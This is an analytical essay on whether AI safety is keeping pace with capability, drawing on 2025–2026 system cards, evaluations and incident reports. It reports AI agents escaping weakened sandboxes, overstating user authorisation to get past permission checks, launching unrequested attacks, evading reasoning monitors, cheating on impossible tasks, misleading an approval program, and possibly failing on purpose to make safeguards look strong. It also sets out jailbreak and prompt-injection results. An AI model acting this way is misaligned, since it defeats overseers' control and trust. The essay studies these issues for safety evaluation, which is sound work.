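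Measuring safety over time requires updating the tests while keeping the same standard, because attackers invent new jailbreaks. A model that resists every jailbreak known in 2024 may be easy to break in 2026. Researchers would also need to run the new attacks on older models to tell whether newer models are less safe or the attacks have improved.

The tests also have to measure harm that matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known risks that their designers had specified in advance. Most scored responses as pass or fail, so a rude joke could count as much as instructions for a nerve agent. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

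How often people make a request matters too. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of requests for hateful content. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and hateful content 0.14%. Multiplying the failure rates by these shares gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hateful content. The roughly twofold difference on the benchmark becomes a sixfold difference in use. Two other rows in Yu and colleagues' table don't follow from this formula. The calculation also leaves out severity, and a single failure may be too many for the worst harms.

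Detecting rare failures takes very large tests. If a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, all resembling the situations that matter.

Finally, the tests must remain informative when models recognise them. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it knows it is being tested and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 60% of tests, its measured failure rate is 4%. A more capable successor that recognises 90% will appear to fail 1% of the time, although both fail 10% of the time in real use. The successor could meet a 2% standard without being safer. Adjusting for capability might cancel the false improvement, but it wouldn't reveal the true failure rate.

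Developers can reduce this problem by checking test results against records of real use, at least for failures common enough to appear there. They can also plant a known fault in a model, like the one that made a model misbehave when a prompt mentioned the sea, and see whether testers who don't know about it can find it. For some dangers, they can test the safeguards rather than whether the model behaves well, by telling a model to sabotage a task and counting how often the monitoring system catches it. This test can work even if the model knows it is being tested, but the model has to try its hardest. A model could make the safeguards look stronger than they are by failing on purpose.

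## Is the gap widening in current AI systems?

Nobody has published a set of tests that meets all of these requirements over several years. The best substitute is a single test run on several successive models. Developers and outside testers produced a fair number of such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. Most come from Anthropic, which publishes a report called a system card with each new model. Its results may not hold for other companies, and it does most of the testing itself.

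Anthropic's models are all called Claude. In 2026 its Sonnet models were generally less capable than its Opus and Mythos models. Fable, which Anthropic offers to the public, is the same model as Mythos with stricter safeguards.

### How fast is capability growing?

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, mainly for abilities that could become dangerous. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

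Globaia, a group that makes charts from published data, puts the longest horizon in METR's series at two seconds in 2019 and roughly 17 hours in April 2026, an increase of about fifteen doublings. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 129 days, or grown about sevenfold a year.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it can no longer measure the best models reliably. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. These horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, which is a low standard. Someone who needs a model to succeed 99% of the time can trust it only with much shorter tasks.

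The research group Epoch AI combines more than fifty benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Globaia's chart, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that progress became 90% faster starting in April 2024.

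A second speed-up may have happened since. METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, interviews and the scores of unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary of METR's 5 November report, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index rose by about 15 points per year before October 2025 and by 29 per year afterwards. Including other companies' models reduces the speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

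Anthropic had interpreted its data differently in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described Claude Mythos Preview's leap in April as a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper. A single jump and a lasting speed-up are hard to tell apart in the first few months.

Epoch's index has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year, while METR's time horizon has multiplied, so the problem of units also arises with real data. Capability is certainly growing fast, but how far it has pulled ahead of anything else depends on the scale used to measure it.

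### Resistance to misuse

The clearest improvement in safety is that experts now take longer to break a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer almost any harmful request of a given kind. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second.

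That is a fortyfold increase in effort. METR's time horizon grows less than threefold over six months, but it measures hours of software work rather than hours of jailbreaking, so the ratio between the two increases doesn't show how much faster safety is improving. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Seven hours of work may discourage a curious amateur, but it is very little for a group that has already decided to make a weapon and can share whatever it finds.

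Anthropic's system cards for later models show gains in some areas and losses in others. Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did about as well as Mythos 5 over longer conversations, and instructions added by Anthropic's website improved its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports an improvement over Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons, but worse results on surveillance and influence operations. Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate security work, which suggests that Anthropic had changed the balance between refusing and helping.

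Models have become harder to hijack through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an AI agent will obey them. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Fable 5's card, reported that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 then became Anthropic's most robust model on an outside benchmark of such attacks, and Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its card. But Anthropic also found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some situations.

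Safeguards have also become less of a nuisance. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, the company has lowered the alignment tax, because customers get the same protection with fewer blocked requests. The drop alone doesn't show this, since a weaker filter would also block less.

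### Do models stay within their limits?

An AI agent normally works in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from the rest of the computer or network. Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Anthropic then counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Scenarios in which it went outside |
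|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 3.1% |

These figures, which Help Net Security reported, are the best evidence that the gap can shrink. The rate fell to about a twelfth of its starting value within five months, while the models became more capable. There were too few scenarios to tell the last two results apart, so most of the improvement had happened by late September.

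The test is more useful because the scenarios tempt the model to escape. A model fails its task if it gives up but can complete it by escaping, so the test measures whether the model will accept failure rather than break a rule. But the test belongs to Anthropic, which also trained the models and had strong reasons to train against this behaviour after the incidents described below. A model can learn not to escape sandboxes without becoming more careful about other limits.

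A British test found worse behavior in a newer OpenAI model than in an earlier one. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

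A completed attack takes skill as well as willingness. OpenAI says that Astra is a significant jump in cyber capability and meets the "Critical" threshold in its safety policy. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, but Sol finished only a fifth of its attempts and Astra finished nearly all of them, Sol would score about 6% and Astra nearly 30%, though the two were equally willing. Astra was the more dangerous model to leave unsupervised in either case, but counting attempts separately from successes would show whether it was also more willing to attack.

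Honesty has improved in some ways too. According to Digital Applied's reading of the Fable 5 card, the model summarised its own coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older and weaker Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task. But it was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic scored it better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but slightly worse than Opus 5, which had come out five weeks earlier.

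While monitoring use in its own offices, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that each time the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

Training can reduce deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models to read and reason about principles against deceiving people. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards. This is a better comparison than one between two different products because it started from the same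 model. But the researchers also found that models often realised they were being tested, which made them behave better.

### Can people still read a model's reasoning?

If a reasoning model writes out an honest account of its reasoning, a monitor, usually another AI model, can read it and raise an alarm before anything goes wrong. According to Digital Applied's summary of the Fable 5 card, when Anthropic had the model attempt sabotage, none of its attempts got past a monitor that could read its reasoning, but 9.2% did when the model stopped narrating what it was doing.

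The danger is that a model might learn to write reasoning that doesn't match how it reaches its answers. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. It was also the first model to beat Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests of covert ability. In one test, LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor detecting it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview. It did no better than Mythos Preview on another test of covert ability.

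Between the two models, Anthropic replaced its monitor with a stronger one. The card therefore allows a comparison of each model with the monitor of its own time:

| Model | Monitor | Undetected successes, with reasoning | Undetected successes, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Opus 4.6 | 15% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Opus 4.8 | 13.9% | 22% |

The monitor kept up with the model only when the model reasoned first. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 wasn't significantly better than Mythos Preview at undermining its oversight. That is a fair summary of the results with prior reasoning (first column), but it understates the change without it (second column), where the success rate rose by almost half.

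Few published results measure a safety lag as directly as these, which compare what a model can do with what its developer could catch on the same date. They also show why testing models alone can mislead. With an unchanged monitor, Anthropic would have found a large decline in what it could catch. It recovered much of that loss by using a more capable model as the monitor, but it can keep doing so only while it has a trustworthy model nearly as capable as the one being monitored.

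OpenAI's researchers were fairly optimistic about readable reasoning a year earlier. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the scale then in use had not made reasoning much harder to monitor. It also found that a smaller model thinking for longer could match a larger one thinking briefly and be easier to monitor, though it cost more to run. A developer willing to spend more on computing can therefore get more readable reasoning. The models in the study are now old, and models from 2026 have had much more training.

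### Do models behave well because they recognise the test?

Evaluation awareness has risen on Anthropic's own measure. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the figures for four models. To produce them, Anthropic gave an AI investigator tools for reading a model's internal activity and had it review transcripts from an automated test of the model's behaviour. A second AI system scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice.

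Opus 5 scored 6 or more on 32% of its transcripts in July, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security adds that outputs from Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often included suspicions of being tested than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Other measures have been less consistent. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of an earlier card, Mowshowitz noted that the model's outputs mentioned being tested more often than those of its recent predecessors. A second set of data suggested the opposite, but Anthropic believed the first result.

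Rising test awareness does not seem to explain all of the improvement in the sandbox test. Suppose, as the worst case, that a model never escapes when it recognises a test, and that it recognises sandbox scenarios as often as it recognises the other transcripts. Mythos 5.1, which escaped in 21% of scenarios overall, would then have escaped in 32% of those it took to be real. The corresponding figure for Mythos 5.2 would be 5.4%, which is still about a sixfold improvement.

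For awareness to explain the whole fall, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise about 90% of the sandbox scenarios as tests. This is possible, partly because most of the scenarios have no honest solution, which is unusual in ordinary work and might show the model that it is being tested. The 43% also comes from a different test, and a model may recognise a test in ways that Anthropic's tools don't detect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this possibility among the limits of its assessment.

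Cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that awareness of being tested has on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The 43% figure shows that recognising a test affected some choice, but that choice might have been trivial. Apollo and OpenAI showed in 2025 that researchers can measure the effect by changing whether a model believes it is being tested and seeing whether it behaves differently. If Anthropic published such results for each model, outsiders could correct its other scores for the effect. Until then, each reported improvement in behaviour is less certain than the previous one.

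### The developers' own risk ratings

Anthropic also gives an overall judgement of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe. It has gone up by one step.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Very low |
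| July 2026 | Opus 5 | No new concerning alignment properties |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The first rating, which covers sabotage by the two models, comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives the ratings for Fable 5 and Opus 5. There is a similar change in the weaker Sonnet range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models.

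Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August. It cited greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". So the company had become less sure of its own knowledge, though it had not measured worse behaviour.

A rating can also get worse while behaviour improves. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far "by a significant margin" but also thought it probably posed a greater alignment risk than any before it. Both can be true. If a new model does harmful things half as often but each one does three times the damage, the expected harm goes up by half. Whether safety appears to be improving therefore depends on whether we measure behaviour or risk.

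METR has reviewed several of these judgements, with mixed results. In March, METR (2026) thought the evidence in Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 was generally presented clearly. In May, METR (2026) found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI doing AI research. It objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low in November, but described the ratings as "ultimately a function of vibes".

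He has a point, since Anthropic doesn't attach probabilities to "very low" and "low". The risk could have doubled or grown tenfold. The change is still informative because Anthropic raised its risk rating despite having commercial reasons to sound reassuring, but it can't show how much the gap grew.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 26 August, METR published its *Brief independent investigation* of the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored.

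The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found that its agents had probably been responsible on 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

Two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dated the earliest test to April.

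Reports of this kind can increase even when models break rules less often. Suppose that in one year a company's agents carry out a million tasks and break a rule in 1 of every 1,000. Of those violations, 1% do real damage, and the company notices and reports half of the damaging ones, which makes 5 incidents. The next year its agents carry out ten million tasks and break a rule in only 1 of every 5,000. But the agents are more capable, so 5% of violations do real damage, and the company now notices 80% of the damaging ones. It reports 80 incidents, sixteen times as many as the year before, although the rate of rule-breaking has fallen by four fifths.

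There is some evidence for each part of that calculation. According to Globaia, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Mythos 5.1 worked around filters and permission checks in just under 0.01% of completions. At that rate, a million completions would include almost a hundred cases. But there is no matching figure for 2025, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the rise in incidents came from greater use.

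Capability must have mattered too. An agent that lacks the skill to break into a company can't cause an incident that way, however readily it oversteps its limits. GPT-4's worst failures were things it wrote, but a model that meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity can do far more damage by making the same kind of mistake.

Better detection explains some of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic now has one monitor that can block an agent's action before it runs and another that reads everything afterwards. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. With this much monitoring, Anthropic will find more incidents. But it didn't disclose breaches from as early as April until the end of July, so for some months the public record made its models look safer than they were. Better detection also can't explain the Hugging Face attack, which another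 company noticed.

The remaining possibility is worse safety, and people appear to be as much at fault for the incidents as the models. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated but weren't. A working sandbox makes even a reckless agent fairly harmless, so these were failures of containment, which a safety range partly depends on.

The incidents are therefore strong evidence for the field claim, because both companies ran systems that they couldn't contain at the time. They are weak evidence for the trend claim, because supporting it would require the number of incidents per task, by severity, for at least two periods in which the company looked equally hard for incidents. METR's and OpenAI's reports explain one attack in detail, but they don't provide these numbers.

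### Which gap is growing?

Whether these results show a widening gap depends partly on the standard for safety. If a model counts as safe when it goes outside the sandbox in fewer than 5% of scenarios, Anthropic's strongest model in June failed badly and its strongest model in November passed, so the company's delay on this property fell to zero. If the threshold is 1%, none of the five models passed.

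The delay also grows automatically if the standard is one that no model has ever met. By December 2025, the UK institute had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. If "safe" means experts can't find a universal jailbreak, the safety range still covers only models too weak to need safeguards. The delay then gets a year longer every year, even though the experts have to work forty times as hard to find one.

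Some of the improvements may also be by-products of capability, as improvements in many older safety scores were. They still make the models safer, but they are weaker evidence of whether safety research is catching up.

In the table below, "shrinking" and "growing" describe the gap between capability and each protection. The last column shows where no result supports a difference, a ratio or a delay.

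| Property | Direction | Strength of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Better, but experts still succeed | Moderate: two models and one kind of misuse | A shrinking delay if the standard is a few hours of expert effort; a growing one if it is no jailbreak at all |
| Refusing harmful requests | Mixed | Moderate: same developer, different topics | None of the three |
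| Resistance to prompt injection | Mostly better | Moderate: several models, mostly the developer's tests | Possibly a shrinking delay |
| Staying inside a sandbox (Anthropic) | Much better | Moderate: a large test, but models may recognise it | A shrinking delay at a 5% standard |
| Avoiding unrequested attacks (OpenAI) | Worse | Moderate: an outside test, but it mixes skill with willingness | A growing difference in failure rates |
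| Catching hidden actions when a model reasons first | About level | Moderate: one developer and one test | A roughly constant ratio |
| Catching hidden actions when it doesn't | Worse | Moderate: one developer and one test | A growing difference and ratio |
| Behaving the same when a test is recognised | Unknown, while recognition is rising | Moderate for the rise, weak for its effect | None of the three, and more doubt about the other rows |
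| Anthropic's overall risk rating | Worse by one step | Weak as a measurement | None of the three |
| Serious incidents | More reported in 2026 | Strong that containment failed, weak on the trend | A gap that exists now, with no rate of growth |

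## Could AI systems do the safety research in time?

Anthropic recovered much of its ability to catch hidden sabotage by using a more capable model as the monitor. Many people in the field hope to use more capable models for safety research in general, so that each generation of AI systems does most of the work of making the next one safe.

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics who accused Yudkowsky of relying on parables, bases this hope on the idea that judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it. He argues that people should therefore be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than they are is behaving badly, and train it by adjusting its rewards accordingly. Once aligned, that system can help them align a slightly smarter one, and so on. Barnett thinks this could plausibly continue to any level of intelligence. He counts GPT-4's apparently ethical behaviour as evidence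 that the early steps are easy, but grants that it doesn't prove the later ones will be.

The first step has exceptions. For example, proving that the seL4 operating-system core was correct took far more work than writing it. A rough check would have taken much less effort, but a clever and untrustworthy program could pass one.

Each step depends on all the earlier ones. If each handover has a 95% chance of success, ten in a row have about a 60% chance of all succeeding. Taking smaller steps makes each one safer but requires more of them. OpenAI researchers tried a simple chain in 2023, with each model supervising a slightly larger one. It helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Those models only passed labels along, though, and a model that could reason carefully about what people want might do better.

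### How much faster would safety research have to go?

Even if the chain holds, it has to be quick enough. Suppose that at today's pace *W* years of safety work remain and dangerous capability is *T* years away, and that AI then makes capability research *a* times faster and safety research *b* times faster. Dangerous capability arrives after *T*/*a* years and the safety work is finished after *W*/*b* years, so safety is ready in time only if *b*/*a* is at least *W*/*T*.

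If *W* is 6 and *T* is 3, AI has to speed up safety research twice as much as capability research.

| Capability speed-up (*a*) | Safety speed-up (*b*) | Danger arrives after | Safety is ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 1 | 2 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 3 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 6 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 6 | 10 | 6 months | 7 months |

An AI that speeds up safety and capability research equally would shorten the time developers have to wait for safety to catch up, but it wouldn't eliminate the wait, however large the speed-up. A threefold speed-up of both would cut the wait from three years to one.

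Nobody knows *W* or *T*, and *W* may grow if more capable systems fail in new ways. The speed-ups will also change over time, and *b* is partly a choice, because a company decides how many of its AI agents work on safety. The calculation treats all research as equally easy to speed up. If two of the six years of safety work are trials that AI can't shorten, the safety work will take at least two years. Then, if capability research speeds up by a factor of more than 1.5, the danger arrives before the safety work is done, whatever *b* is.

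Work that only people can do has a similar effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude was writing so much code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can go. Suppose AI does 95% of capability work and 80% of safety work ten times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed. Capability research then goes about 6.9 times faster and safety research only 3.6 times faster. The ratio of safety speedup to capability speedup is about a half, where the example requires two, even though AI speeds up all the work it does by the same factor.

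The companies' own figures show that AI does a lot of their research work, but they don't give *a* or *b*. If writing code takes 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project is only about 1.6 times faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun published research from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later, but rerunning a study is much easier than designing one. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this help. None of these figures separates safety research from capability research.

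### Fixing ten known failures

Experiments provide better evidence about safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models. Anthropic's blog had earlier published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

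Four of the ten failures concern honesty: flattering the user, lying, making claims that a source doesn't support, and hiding uncertainty. Two involve outsiders, who may use jailbreaks or hide instructions in a document. The other four are seeking power, showing social bias, revealing private information, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wanted.

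Five copies of Claude worked on each failure in parallel. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The copies shared their results and kept working for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

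The score measures what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closes. If a model scored 40 out of 100 before training and 70 afterwards, the method closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero.

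The researchers also rejected any method that damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They counted a drop in score as damage only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below the original model's score, so a method that caused a small loss could still pass.

By this measure, Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. For each failure, the methods also improved results on an extra test that the agents didn't know about, and they improved results on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely found tricks for particular tests. When the agents worked towards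 a single test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The researchers had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Claude beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

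For deception, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic reports a much larger lead in its summary, with Claude closing 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but that second figure is an average over six researchers.

The contest was also unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Because the scores are noisy, picking the highest makes the winning method look better than it is. The strongest researchers, at the leading companies, might also have done better with more time and computing power.

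The costs are more informative than the scores. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, and each researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding processors, while one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200. If a problem can be solved by trying 150 methods and keeping the best, AI can already try them very cheaply.

Most of the agents' methods weren't new. For flattery, 98% of the proposals used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-flattering answers. The agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in 30 that didn't. They still needed people, who had already chosen the failures and the tests and written the rules.

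A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, though it may have missed other cases. In most of the flagged cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

The most important caveat for the ratio *b*/*a* is that feedback may be slow for some safety problems. Half-hour training runs let the agents test hundreds of ideas. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and Chen and colleagues worry that progress on those would be slower than progress on capability. A processor can run more than 17,000 half-hour tests in a year, but only about 120 three-day tests.

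### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues instead asked agents running the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model for tables of data was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power.

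The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a software bug and extend the deadline. The agents' hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with.

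The agents lacked judgement about evidence. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or invented datasets, gave them up within ten hours, and wrote papers reporting negative results that the experiments were too weak to support. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

These results partly support Barnett's claim that judging is easier than producing. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But both papers were bad, so the results don't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. Its criticism didn't help much, because the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

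Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Newer models have not passed a similar test in the natural and computational sciences. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents wrote 135 follow-up papers, and none met every condition. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted.

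The integrity check was strict, since a paper failed if it broke a single condition, and six of the nine agents never passed it. There are signs of progress, as GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so the results may be biased in its favour.

AI systems seem weakest at deciding what is worth studying. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had two other AI models review five papers on questions that an AI had chosen. The models' average marks were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) finds that people still play a pivotal role in forming ideas. It studied the creation of benchmarks, the part of the work that people did for Claude in the experiment on the ten failures.

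AI can therefore speed up safety research a great deal once somebody has found a way to score solutions to a problem. It also speeds up capability research, probably by more, because more capability problems already come with a score. But many safety experiments need little computing power, so a given budget pays for more attempts. It is not known which effect is larger, and safety would have a twofold advantage only if the second were clearly larger.

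### Errors that look like good research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why so much safety research is hard to score. Capability researchers train a model, measure what it can do, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know what a powerful system will do when it has the chance to cause serious harm, but they can't safely give it that chance. They have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or answers to questions about honesty, and then judge how much the results tell them about the real danger.

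Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think this judgement could go badly wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an AI system might give a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it.

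Combining many results creates another risk, because they may all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Suppose a developer begins with even odds that its next model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and ten papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a risk of about 0.1%. If they all share one doubtful assumption, they may count for no more than a single paper, which would leave the risk at about 33%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model are likely to share more of them, because they have the same training and habits of thought.

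Many AI errors are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. The testers could recognise the cheating because they knew the tasks had no solution, but nobody knows the answer to an open alignment question in advance.

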